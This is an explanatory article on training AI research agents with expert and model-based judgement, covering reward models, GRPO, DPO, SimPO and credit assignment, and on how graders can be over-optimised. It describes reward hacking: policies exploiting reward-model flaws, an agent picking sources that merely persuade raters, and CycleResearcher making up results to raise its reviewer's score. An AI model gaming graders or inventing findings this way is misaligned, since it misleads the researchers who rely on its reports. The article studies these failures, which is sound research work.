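# Training research agents on expert judgement, and the risk of over-optimising against it

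## How human judgement is turned into a training signal

A research agent is an AI system that carries out steps of research, such as searching the literature, proposing an idea, planning an experiment, running it or writing up the result. Most are large language models with access to tools like a code interpreter and a web browser. Developers can train such a model by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an output, a grader gives it a number (the reward), and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A rule determines the reward for a sum or a game of chess, but the reward for a research plan usually comes, directly or indirectly, from experts' judgement of the plan.

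### What research agents do, and what no program can check

By late 2026 agents do a fair amount of real research. *An open agentic AI co-scientist for clinical and biomedical discovery* (Roberts, Abrams and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenScientist, an open-source system that takes a biomedical scientist's question, searches the literature, generates hypotheses and runs the analyses. OpenAI says agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes twelve weeks in which agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies and reviewed each other's papers, while humans set the topics and budgets.

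Two AI judges compared 202 of those papers blind with recent human preprints. They scored the agents' papers higher on experimental rigour (9.02 against 7.00 out of 10) and lower on novelty (7.05 against 7.45), according to the Russian-language report *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026). AI judges are not fully trustworthy, but the pattern is plausible, because a program can rerun code to check whether the numbers match but has no similar way to check whether the question was worth asking.

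Developers hardly need human opinion where results are easy to check. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics and program search, where verifying a candidate takes almost no effort, with biology, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Some research tasks lack even a slow test. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), Lee, Kim and colleagues asked scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, for 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. About half were exploratory, such as finding where a simulation method fails. An agent given such a task has to decide which experiment would answer the question, and it has no single metric to improve.

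*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly what goes wrong when agents do research. The team took one central question from each of two unpublished papers under submission to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave each question to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage, rented graphics processors and access to the open web. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers. The agents handled the engineering well, surveying the literature, debugging machines and running hundreds of experiments, but the research itself was poor. On a six-point scale modelled on conference reviews, one paper got a 2 (reject) and the other a 1 (strong reject).

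Both agents started from hypotheses that the reviewers found reasonable, even close to their own early ideas, but dropped them after small tests on hand-picked or synthetic data. One agent was looking for a signal inside a model that would show when the kind of data it was given had changed. After a handful of candidates failed, it concluded that no such signal existed, which the reviewer Viet Nguyen called "a huge leap".

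Two papers make a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were reading. Some of the core team are also on record as doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near, as they themselves disclose. Still, neither rejection was close, and a rerun of one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way. Newer models don't seem to have fixed the problem either. When Lee and colleagues had nine agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 among them, write 135 follow-up papers, not one met all the conditions that the scientists had set. (The bar was strict, and GPT-6 Astra also did the grading.)

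An experienced researcher often spots a premature conclusion that no unit test would catch, which is a reason to try using the researcher's verdict as the reward. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) identifies two main ways to reward a research agent. A program can check the work, which can include using the measured result of an experiment, or a language model can judge it. The language model's judgements need some link to human judgement, and the standard way to build that link is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

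### From comparisons to a reward model

A training run may need scores for hundreds of thousands of outputs, which is more than experts have time to provide. RLHF therefore collects a limited number of human judgements, trains a model to predict them, and uses that model to score everything else.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method that most later work follows, which OpenAI used to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The raters were about 40 contractors judging answers to ordinary user requests, but the same method applies to scientists judging research. The contractors first wrote example answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, which produced a decent starting model. For each of some 33,000 prompts, the contractors then ranked between four and nine outputs from best to worst.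 A ranking of $K$ outputs contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairwise comparisons, so a ranking of nine yields 36.

It is easier to say which of two research ideas is better than to give each a mark out of ten. Most people would struggle to decide whether an idea deserves a 6 or a 7, and one person's 6 is another's 8. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason for judging research ideas in pairs.

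The next step is to fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects those numbers to people's choices. If outputs $a$ and $b$ have scores $r_a$ and $r_b$, the probability that a person prefers $a$ is

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$$

If two research plans score 1.2 and 0.2, the difference is 1, and the model gives a probability of $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%, that a rater will prefer the first plan. Scores of 5.2 and 4.2 would give the same probability, because only the difference counts. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%.

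Fitting means adjusting the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the rater picks the first plan, which the model scored higher, and 1.31 if the rater picks the second. In the second case, the update moves the two scores closer together.

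Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that this approach allows for noisy or unreliable raters. However, it allows only for random mistakes. If every expert overrates confident prose, the reward model will score it highly too and still fit the data very well.

In Ouyang and colleagues' data, a reward model predicted a contractor's choice about as well as another contractor would have. Contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of the contractors they had trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other contractors 69.6% of the time. In both cases, the models were wrong on more than one pair in four.

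### Training the policy against the reward model

The policy is the model being trained. It writes an output for each prompt, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Without any other constraint, this would push the policy towards outputs that the reward model overrates. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes the extreme case, in which a policy exploits flaws in the reward model and writes nonsense. Over-optimisation is the general term for training that still raises the score but no longer improves quality.

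The usual precaution is to charge the policy for moving away from where it started:

$$\max_{\pi} \;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big( r(x,y) \big) \; - \; \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the output, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the starting model. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over outputs from the current policy. If the policy is now ten times as likely as the starting model to write a particular plan, and $\beta$ is 0.1, the plan's reward falls by $0.1 \times \log 10 \approx 0.23$.

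The KL penalty is used because a reward model has learned from only a certain range of outputs. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) explains that the penalty keeps the policy from straying far outside that range. But it measures only distance, so a brilliant new kind of plan is penalised as much as an equally unfamiliar piece of nonsense.

InstructGPT used an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which normally trains a second large model alongside the policy to estimate how much reward to expect. Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, does without it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the method for mathematics, and both Tong and colleagues and Falck and colleagues use versions of it for research tasks. The policy writes a group of outputs for the same prompt, the grader scores them all, and each output's advantage is its score relative to the group:

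$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

If four plans score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.22. Dividing each score's difference from the mean by the standard deviation gives advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training makes the two plans above the mean more likely and the two below it less likely, with a cap on how much any single update can reward a change in a plan's probability.

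Dividing by the standard deviation can amplify an unreliable grader's errors. Changing the scores to 0.47, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.53 leaves the advantages exactly the same. A grader that can barely separate four plans therefore changes the policy as much as one that separates them widely, even if the small gaps are pure noise. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on these methods, lists this as one of GRPO's biases, since a smaller spread in the scores produces larger advantages.

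*DeepSeekMath* keeps a KL penalty with a weight of 0.04. Some later work drops it, including *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which uses a fixed rule to check answers to mathematics problems. Dropping the penalty is easier to defend when the reward comes from a rule than when it comes from a model's prediction of a person's judgement.

### Best-of-n and direct preference methods

Best-of-n leaves the policy unchanged. The system samples $n$ outputs, the grader scores each one, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. This takes $n$ times as much computing at every use, but it is simple and hard to break. It is also a mild form of optimisation against the grader. The KL divergence between the selected outputs and ordinary ones is at most $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 1.8 for 16 samples and 3.6 for 100. Developers can also train a policy on the selected outputs, so that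 it learns to produce them at the first attempt.

Direct preference methods need no separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which rests on a neat piece of algebra. The KL-penalised objective above has an exact solution, in which the reward of an output equals $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Put that expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and the constant cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself, for a preferred output $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$:

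$$-\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)} \right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of preferred outputs relative to rejected ones, with no separate scoring step. Its drawback is that the comparisons usually come from the starting model and stay fixed as the policy changes. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that a separate reward model has the advantages of scoring new outputs that no person has labelled and letting developers test it on its own. Like a reward model, DPO can misrepresent raters' preferences, because the ratio of probabilities that serves as its reward may not fit their choices.

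### Quality, rating and score

All these methods involve three quantities that are easy to run together. One is the quality of the work. Another is the rating an expert gives it. The last is the grader's score, which in most of these methods is the only one that training uses. Write them as $q$, $e$ and $s$:

$$s - q = (s - e) + (e - q)$$

The first bracket is grader error, the gap between the score and the rating an expert would give. The second is rater error, the gap between the expert's rating and the actual quality.

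Suppose a research agent proposes to use a public dataset of hospital scans to predict which patients will develop a certain disease, and to compare its method with eleven older ones. Nobody knows that all the scans of patients who later fell ill come from one hospital's machine, so a model can succeed by recognising the machine. We would learn almost nothing from the study as planned, and its quality is 3 out of 10. An expert who reads the plan without opening the data gives it a 6. The grader gives it an 8 because plans with many comparison methods tended to win in its training data. The grader's score is 5 points too high, with 3 points from rater error and 2 from grader error.

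The two errors need different fixes. Thousands more ratings from similar experts might lower the grader's score to 6, which would match the experts' rating but still be 3 points too high. If the expert looks at the data and changes the rating to 3, a grader trained on the old ratings will still give the same score. The errors can also cancel out. A grader that marks down all medical plans for no good reason might correctly give this one a 3, but a developer checking it against the expert's 6 would record a failure.

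Both errors turn up in practice. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents that had an AI reviewer for their own drafts. The reviewer mostly returned "weak reject" on papers that the human experts rejected outright, which is grader error in the lenient direction. The same team says that a reliable automated judge of research could drive fast progress through reinforcement learning, but that it could not tell how accurate its AI reviewers were. Both of the agents' papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have seemed just as accurate.

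The evidence cited for rater error comes from 2014 and 2021, when NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions to accept or reject. If each paper had one correct decision, one committee was wrong each time they disagreed, so their average error rate was at least about an eighth. That estimate doesn't count mistakes that both committees made.

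Checking a grader against experts can expose the grader's errors but not errors in the experts' own judgement, because their rankings are the standard of correctness. Falck and colleagues compared their automated judge with 117 rankings from 20 people who held or were working towards doctorates, a serious effort by the standards of the field, but the comparison could not show whether those rankings were right. Testing that requires evidence that doesn't depend on the same experts' opinions, such as the results when a laboratory runs the study.

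## Training research agents on feedback from researchers

In 2021, OpenAI used ratings from ordinary contractors to train an agent that answered questions by browsing the web. Several groups now want to train agents on feedback from working scientists, which is much harder to collect. So far, they have mostly trained on substitutes for it.

### Comparisons of cited answers

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only browser. At each step the model read a short summary of its situation and issued one command, such as running a search, following a link or quoting a passage. When it stopped browsing, it wrote an answer that cited the passages it had quoted. Nearly all the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. GPT-3 could not yet use the browser's commands, so the team first trained it to imitate about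 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same browser.

The team then collected about 21,500 comparisons. In each one, a person read two answers to the same question, along with the quoted passages, and said which was better or called it a tie. The passages let a rater check a claim without researching the question from scratch. The team used about 16,000 of the comparisons to train a reward model and the rest for evaluation.

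Best-of-n worked better than reinforcement learning. Raters preferred the best of 64 answers, as chosen by the reward model, to a single answer from the imitation-trained model 68% of the time. With reinforcement learning against the same reward model, the figure was only 58%, and adding reinforcement learning to best-of-n brought no significant benefit. Nakano and colleagues suggest this is because browsing is unpredictable, so an agent with 64 attempts sees many more websites and can judge what it found with hindsight.

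Raters also preferred the best-of-64 system's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. The comparison with the demonstrators is more informative, because they used the same browser as the system and wrote in a similar style, while many Reddit answers took little effort. A model that only imitated the demonstrators would probably not do better than 50%, so the raters' comparisons seem to have improved the system.

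The agent chooses the evidence its raters see. Suppose someone asks whether a supplement improves memory, and the agent finds one enthusiastic article and several cautious reviews. If it quotes only the article, it can give a clear answer with a source that fully supports it. The rater checks the quotation, finds that it matches and prefers this answer to a vaguer one. Nakano and colleagues warn that the agent may pick sources because raters find them convincing, which would exploit rater error.

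### Feedback without training

Google's Co-Scientist takes feedback from scientists without training the underlying model. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a team of agents that all run on Google's Gemini model. A scientist states a research goal and any constraints in ordinary language, and can later criticise the system's ideas or suggest new ones. Some agents generate hypotheses, others review them using web searches, and others revise them.

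A ranking agent compares the hypotheses in pairs by simulating a scientific debate. The results determine each hypothesis's Elo rating, the measure used to rank chess players. Elo is the Bradley-Terry model on a different scale, where a hypothesis rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the time. The other agents use feedback from this tournament to write better hypotheses.

Across 203 research goals, the tournament ratings of Co-Scientist's hypotheses kept rising as the system used more computing time. On 15 problems set by biomedical experts, its hypotheses were eventually rated above the experts' own best guesses. But the ranking agent that judges the tournament is part of the system, so an idea that has survived many rounds of revision and ranking should do well whether or not a scientist would like it. Better evidence comes from a blind test in which experts rated Co-Scientist's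 hypotheses above those of other AI systems for novelty and impact. That result is encouraging, though the test covered only 11 problems.

None of this changes Gemini's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If a scientist explains why a proposed control is useless, Co-Scientist can use the comment for the rest of the project, but Gemini may well propose the same control to the next scientist. Training Gemini on the comment could help it avoid the same mistake with other users and on related problems. It could also save computing, because a trained model may find a good answer on the first attempt when an untrained one would need many rounds.

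Training on researchers' feedback would also pass on their mistakes. A scientist's groundless dislike of a method can spoil one project if the feedback stays in the conversation, and possibly thousands if the agent is trained on it.

### Turning corrections into training data

Scientists often correct the agents they work with, and Xue, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *ScienceBuddy*, propose turning these corrections into training tasks. ScienceBuddy is a workspace where researchers give an agent biomedical questions and data, inspect its results and ask for changes. The system is meant to turn the finished conversation into a self-contained version of the task, without the agent's old answer, and a rubric (a written list of criteria for judging a new attempt). A policy can then try the task afresh, and a grader can score the result against the rubric.

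In one real conversation, a researcher wanted a study of how the gene JAK1 relates to immunotherapy outcomes in small-cell lung cancer. The researcher then narrowed the request to JAK1 itself, leaving its regulation and the interactions between cells for later. A rubric made from this exchange could require a plan to focus on JAK1 alone and to look for associations before investigating mechanisms.

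Xue and colleagues don't treat a researcher's approval as proof that an answer is right. Follow-up messages are also easy to misread. "Now split the patients by age" might be a complaint about the analysis or just the next request. In one of their experiments, a language model classifies each reply as an acceptance, a correction, new information, a new requirement or ambiguous, and only a correction counts against the previous answer. They use the resulting score only to diagnose failures, not as the reward in reinforcement learning.

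Xue and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on biology tasks with known answers from existing benchmarks, without feedback from real researchers. They alternated reinforcement learning with changes to the agent's harness, the instructions and procedures that surround the model. After three rounds, accuracy on test problems had risen from 42.2% to 73.3%. In a separate experiment, they changed only the harness, using feedback from a language model playing the researcher. That model knew whether each answer was correct and picked its reply from a fixed list. Accuracy rose from 31.1% to 51.1%.

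These large gains for a small model suggest that the training procedure works when the questions have answers. Nobody has yet shown that rubrics made from scientists' corrections would train a better research agent. The two real conversations in *ScienceBuddy* are illustrations, and no one scored an agent against rubrics made from them.

*Sci∏vot* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to providing usable data from scientists. Over about six months, the team ran agents on 26 projects in fields from robotics to earth sciences, and senior researchers stepped in when the agents went wrong. For 248 of these interventions, the team paired the agent's original plan with a corrected one.

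In one project, a small language model scored zero on three groups of coding problems, and the agent proposed switching to a larger model. The senior researcher told it to keep the small model and find suitable tasks. An audit later found that the scores were zero because the scoring program had failed to extract the answers from the model's text. Switching to a larger model would not have fixed that fault.

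Sun and colleagues point out that these pairs are in the format that direct preference optimisation needs. They also propose, as future work, training a preference scorer on the pairs and using its scores as rewards for research agents. They trained nothing themselves, but tested whether existing models could pick the corrected plan, given the project's files from just before the intervention.

Four of the five models picked the agent's rejected plan more often than the corrected one. GPT-6 Astra did best, choosing correctly 59.5% of the time at medium reasoning effort and 63.5% at a higher setting. Thirteen doctoral students and postdocs who were new to the projects, and who could use an AI assistant, chose correctly 73.4% of the time.

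The team deliberately kept cases on which models' answers varied, which excluded cases that nearly every model got right. The models' poor scores therefore don't measure how often models make bad research decisions in general, but they do suggest that an off-the-shelf model would be an unreliable grader for close calls like these.

Giving such a grader more information might not help. On average, the five models got 55.8% right when they saw only the two plans, and 39.2% when they could also read the project's files. The files include the original agent's mistaken explanations, which can make a bad plan look justified. In the coding project, for example, Claude Opus 5 accepted a note's claim that earlier checks had ruled out a scoring fault.

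A scorer trained on the pairs could also learn to recognise differences in wording instead of judging the science. In every pair, the rejected plan originally came from an agent, while the preferred plan is a reconstruction that the language model Grok 4.6 wrote from the project's full history. The team asked for the same format and similar length, but the wording might still differ in ways that reveal which plan was preferred.

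Using the full history could reduce rater error in the data, because later experiments can show whether the researcher was right. But the team left out any correction it could not link to an error by the agent, so the pairs cannot be used to estimate how often senior researchers overrule a good plan.

### The shortage of expert hours

Six months of supervision by senior researchers yielded 248 pairs. At that rate, collecting as many comparisons as WebGPT's reward model was trained on would take about 32 years. The calculation is a little unfair, since the researchers were there to do science, and a correction to a months-long project may be worth many comparisons of short answers. But even a tenfold improvement would leave it at about three years. The number of comparisons matters because it limits how far a policy can be optimised against a reward model before real quality starts to fall.

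Expert judgements are also hard to pool. A contractor hired to rate answers can compare them on almost any everyday question, but a cell biologist can't judge much about a cloth simulation. The time supervision takes also limits how many projects each expert can handle. In Sun and colleagues' projects, the senior researchers checked on progress several times a day.

ScienceBuddy's approach would get more feedback from limited expert time by collecting it from work that researchers do anyway. The alternative is to use a model in place of the experts. *DiscoveryRSI* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did this to train agents that develop biomedical hypotheses. The training signal came from AI critics, whose work filled nearly 5,000 recorded runs, while 27 doctors, medical students and doctoral students reviewed 292 proposals to evaluate the results. Using AI critics makes this volume of feedback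 practical but adds grader error, since nobody has yet calibrated the automated assessments against independent experts.

### One verdict for a long chain of actions

Suppose an agent takes 300 actions over three days, reading papers, writing code and running experiments, and an expert then gives the finished paper a 3 out of 10. The rating alone isn't enough to tell which actions lowered the score. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

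The simplest solution is to give every action in a run the same credit. ScienceBuddy computes one reward at the end of a run, and its version of GRPO gives the same advantage to every token the model wrote in that run. This makes an excellent search less likely if the run scored poorly and a mistake more likely if it scored well. Over many runs these errors tend to cancel, because helpful actions occur more often in the runs that score well.

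The number of runs needed depends on how much one action matters compared with everything else. Say that checking the scoring program raises the final rating by 0.1 on average, while the ratings of otherwise similar runs have a standard deviation of 0.5. With $n$ runs that include the check and $n$ that don't, the standard error of the difference between their average ratings is

$$0.5\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

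This falls to 0.05, half the size of the effect, only when $n$ reaches 200, so it takes about 400 runs to see with reasonable confidence that the check helps. If an expert needs 15 minutes to rate each run, that is about 100 hours of expert time to learn about one kind of decision.

WebGPT had a milder version of the problem, since an answer could follow up to 100 browsing actions and the reward model scored only the end result. As a simple partial remedy, Nakano and colleagues had the model write 15 more answers from the same references after each training episode, so that any differences in score had to come from the writing. This roughly doubled how much the model learned from each sample, but it didn't help identify which searches were useful.

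Zhong and colleagues tackle the problem more directly. In their system, a Lead agent chooses directions, Generation agents propose hypotheses and Evolution agents revise them, while the system keeps a record of who contributed what. AI critics compare the hypotheses in pairs without knowing where they came from. A rating system called TrueSkill, which resembles Elo but also tracks uncertainty, turns the comparisons into a ranking. Each hypothesis that passes a validity check then gets a weight:

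$$q = 0.5 + 1.5 \times r \times \frac{n}{n+2} \times \frac{1}{1+\sigma/8.33}$$

Here $r$ is the share of comparable hypotheses that the hypothesis outranks, $n$ is the number of comparisons and $\sigma$ is the uncertainty of its rating. A hypothesis that outranks 90% of the others after six comparisons, with an uncertainty of 2.08, gets a weight of $0.5 + 1.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.75 \times 0.8 = 1.31$. The system adds 0.25 if the critics judged that the hypothesis was a real improvement on an earlier version or repaired a necessary point, and caps the total at 2.

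One fifth of the weight goes to the Lead agent that assigned the work. The agents that wrote the hypothesis or supplied documented support for it share the rest equally. If one agent wrote the hypothesis and one other supported it, the Lead gets 0.26 and the other two get 0.52 each. Training then makes the actions behind those contributions more likely, with more emphasis on runs that received more credit. Actions that failed, or that have no documented link to the result, receive no credit. Only about 2% of the 291 million tokens in the training data received direct credit.

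This is much more selective than rewarding the whole run, but Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the shares are fixed in advance and do not measure what each agent contributed. If the Generation agent introduces a fatal flaw and the Evolution agent removes it, both still get 0.52. To measure the real contributions, the team would have to restore the project to an earlier point, change one action and run the rest again, repeating this for every action of interest.

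The method also cannot directly penalise a bad decision. Even the lowest-ranked valid hypothesis gets a weight of 0.5, so the model still learns to imitate it, but less strongly.

In DiscoveryRSI, Zhong and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. After two rounds, the average quality of its hypotheses rose from 4.86 to 5.39 out of 10, as judged by GPT-5.6 Sol. Scores for falsifiability rose from 4.00 to 6.20, but importance fell from 6.48 to 6.04 and novelty from 4.87 to 4.58.

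The human reviewers gave the trained model higher marks than OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna for importance and for keeping claims within the evidence, equal marks for novelty, and lower marks on three other criteria. The published human ratings don't cover the model before this training, so they can't confirm the improvement that the AI judge found.

Correcting an agent mid-project avoids much of the credit assignment problem, because the researcher points to the decision that went wrong. In the cloth-simulation project that Sun and colleagues describe, the agent had set four of six parameters to zero in every run, and then proposed a finer search over the other two. A low mark for the final paper would have counted against hundreds of actions, most of them harmless. The senior researcher instead told the agent to fit all six parameters and compare the result with the two-parameter fit. Such specific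 feedback is unusually informative, but the person giving it has to understand the project well and be watching at the right moment.

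## Training on predicted review scores and citation counts

Senior researchers have little time to rate an agent's work, but scientists have judged one another's papers for decades and left records. Some machine-learning conferences publish their reviewers' scores, and databases count how often later papers cite earlier ones. A developer can train a model to predict review scores or citation counts and use its predictions as a reward, which takes almost no new expert time. However, nearly all of these judgements are about papers by human scientists, and the agent in training may write something quite different.

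### A reward model trained on conference reviews

*Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) surveys attempts to automate peer review. Most of the reinforcement learning it describes trains models to write better reviews. CycleResearcher, an early exception, uses model-written reviews to train a model that writes papers.

Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) built two models in *CycleResearcher*. One of them, CycleReviewer, is the reward model. They trained it on about 4,200 submissions to the 2024 round of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, along with the reviewers' comments and scores. The scores run from 1 to 10, with 5 just below the bar for acceptance and 6 just above it. CycleReviewer reads a whole paper and writes several reviews, from the harshest to the most generous, each with a score. The reward is the average of those scores.

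The other model, CycleResearcher, is the policy. Weng and colleagues first trained it to imitate about 12,700 papers that major conferences had accepted. The model takes a list of references with their abstracts and writes a complete paper, including the idea, method, experiments and conclusions.

CycleResearcher runs no experiments. Weng and colleagues state that they had it make up results to speed up training. The reward therefore could not depend on whether a finding was true. Suppose CycleResearcher writes two drafts proposing the same method, and reports an improvement of two percentage points in the first and nine in the second. If CycleReviewer scores the second draft higher, training makes CycleResearcher more likely to report the larger improvement, although neither number came from an experiment.

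### From three drafts to a preference pair

For each of about 4,150 reference lists, the policy wrote three papers and CycleReviewer scored them. The highest-scoring paper became the preferred output, the lowest-scoring became the rejected output, and the middle one was discarded. A preference pair doesn't record the size of the gap between scores, so training would favour a 5.6 paper over a 5.1 paper as strongly as it would favour an 8 over a 2.

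Weng and colleagues then trained the policy on these pairs with SimPO (simple preference optimisation), a relative of the direct preference optimisation (DPO) method. *SimPO* (2024) introduced it as a way to do without the frozen copy of the starting model that DPO needs. For a model with 70 billion parameters, this saves 70 to 140 gigabytes of memory, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The loss for a preferred paper $y_w$ and a rejected paper $y_l$ is

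$$-\log \sigma\!\left( \frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \pi(y_w) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \pi(y_l) - \gamma \right)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the paper, so each of the first two terms is $\beta$ times the average log-probability of a token. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) explains that this average serves as SimPO's reward, which ties the reward to how likely the model is to generate the text. Dividing by the length means that a paper's reward doesn't rise or fall merely because the paper is long. The margin $\gamma$ keeps the loss fairly high until the preferred paper's reward is clearly larger than the other's.

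Suppose $\beta = 2$, $\gamma = 0.5$, and the average log-probability per token is −0.50 for the preferred paper and −0.45 for the rejected one. The expression in the brackets is $-1.0 + 0.9 - 0.5 = -0.6$, and the loss is 1.04. If training moves the averages to −0.40 and −0.60, the expression rises to −0.1 and the loss falls to 0.74.

But the loss would also fall to 0.74 if the averages moved to −0.60 and −0.80. Both papers, including the good one, would then be less likely, and probability would have shifted to other text that nobody scored. Without a reference model to limit the change, a policy can drift far in this way. Weng and colleagues therefore added a second term to the loss that directly raises the probability of the preferred paper.

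Without that term, the policy's average score from CycleReviewer was 4.91, below the 5.12 it got with no preference training, and its papers became repetitive. With the term, the average rose to 5.36.

### Simulated scores and human scores

The smallest of CycleResearcher's three versions, with 12 billion parameters, scored 5.36. CycleReviewer gave 955 human preprints from September 2024 an average of 5.24, and accepted conference papers an average of 5.69. Taken at face value, these scores mean that a small open model wrote slightly better papers than a typical preprint. Preference training accounted for only 0.24 points of the model's score, and most of the rest came from imitating accepted papers.

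Best-of-n made a much bigger difference. When Weng and colleagues generated 100 papers and kept the one that CycleReviewer scored highest, the average score reached 7.02, well above that of the accepted papers. Even the harshest simulated reviewer gave these papers 6.01 on average.

Three experts in natural language processing then read papers chosen in this way, without knowing who had written them. Each scored ten papers by CycleResearcher and ten by the AI Scientist, an earlier system that runs on commercial models. CycleResearcher's papers averaged 4.8 and the AI Scientist's averaged 3.6. Real submissions to ICLR 2024 averaged 5.54, and the accepted ones averaged 6.44.

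CycleReviewer scored the selected papers above accepted conference papers, while human experts scored them below the average submission. The comparison is imperfect because the ICLR scores came from other reviewers, and the three experts rated no human-written papers, so they may have been stricter. They would have to be much stricter to explain a gap of 2.2 points, though, and CycleReviewer is hardly lenient, since it scored accepted papers at only 5.69.

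The experts scored only papers written after the preference training and selected by best-of-n. These may well have been better than CycleResearcher's ordinary output, but by much less than the score implied. The experts' 4.8 may also be too high as a measure of quality, because they too were reading made-up results. They could flag a badly designed experiment, but they could not tell from the text alone that nobody had run it.

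### Why accuracy on human papers does not carry over

Weng and colleagues had tested CycleReviewer before relying on it. They held back 782 ICLR papers and measured how far its scores fell from the human ones. Since nobody knows a paper's true quality, they took one reviewer's score away and used the average of the paper's remaining reviewers as the target. The individual reviewer missed this target by 1.16 points on average and CycleReviewer by 0.92. (Weng and colleagues describe this as a reduction of 26.89%, but the two figures give about 21%.)

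Beating one reviewer is a low bar. Suppose each paper has three reviews, scores have variance $V$, and the scores of any two reviewers of the same paper have correlation $\rho$. The average squared error against the mean of the other two reviewers is then

$$\tfrac{3}{2}(1-\rho)V \;\; \text{for one reviewer}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}(1+\rho)V \;\; \text{for a constant score}$$

The constant score is the overall average, given to every paper without reading it. It has a lower squared error than an individual reviewer's score whenever $\rho$ is below 0.5. *The AI Scientist* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.14 between two reviewers' scores on 500 ICLR papers from 2022. If reviewers agreed that little in 2024, the constant score's squared error would be 56% lower than an individual reviewer's, compared with 39% lower for CycleReviewer.

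CycleReviewer did learn something about which human-written papers do well. It correctly predicted 74% of ICLR's decisions to accept or reject, about as many as an individual reviewer, whereas giving every paper the same verdict would have been right about 53% of the time.

A test on human papers can only check patterns that hold among human papers. In a human submission, a table comparing a new method with twelve others on eight datasets usually means that someone did weeks of careful work, and careful people tend to do other things well too. Suppose that papers with such tables score a full point higher on average, and that CycleReviewer learns to add a point for the table. Its predictions for human papers then improve.

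CycleResearcher can produce the same table in a few seconds because it makes up the numbers. If training teaches it to include one in every paper, every paper gains the extra point without the careful work. CycleReviewer would then score each of these papers a point too high, but its measured error on the 782 human papers would still be 0.92, because neither the reviewer nor those papers have changed. A better or larger test set of human papers wouldn't reveal the problem.

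There is evidence that language models treat machine-written papers differently. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), language-model reviewers accepted 78% of papers written by language models and 49% of those written by people. The gap may reflect bias, but some of the machine-written papers could also have been better. We could not settle this by showing that the reviewers were highly accurate on the human-written papers.

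Newer systems still rely on the same inference. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) compares an automated reviewer with ICLR's decisions on human papers, including 2025 papers that postdate its training data, and finds that it does about as well as human reviewers or better. It then uses that reviewer to score papers by AI systems, and concludes that their quality rises as the underlying models improve. Their quality probably does rise, but the reviewer's success on recent human papers shows only that it wasn't relying on memorised decisions. Checking the reviewer on machine-written papers requires people to score some of them, as Weng and colleagues did in by far the most informative experiment in their paper.

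### Predicting citations

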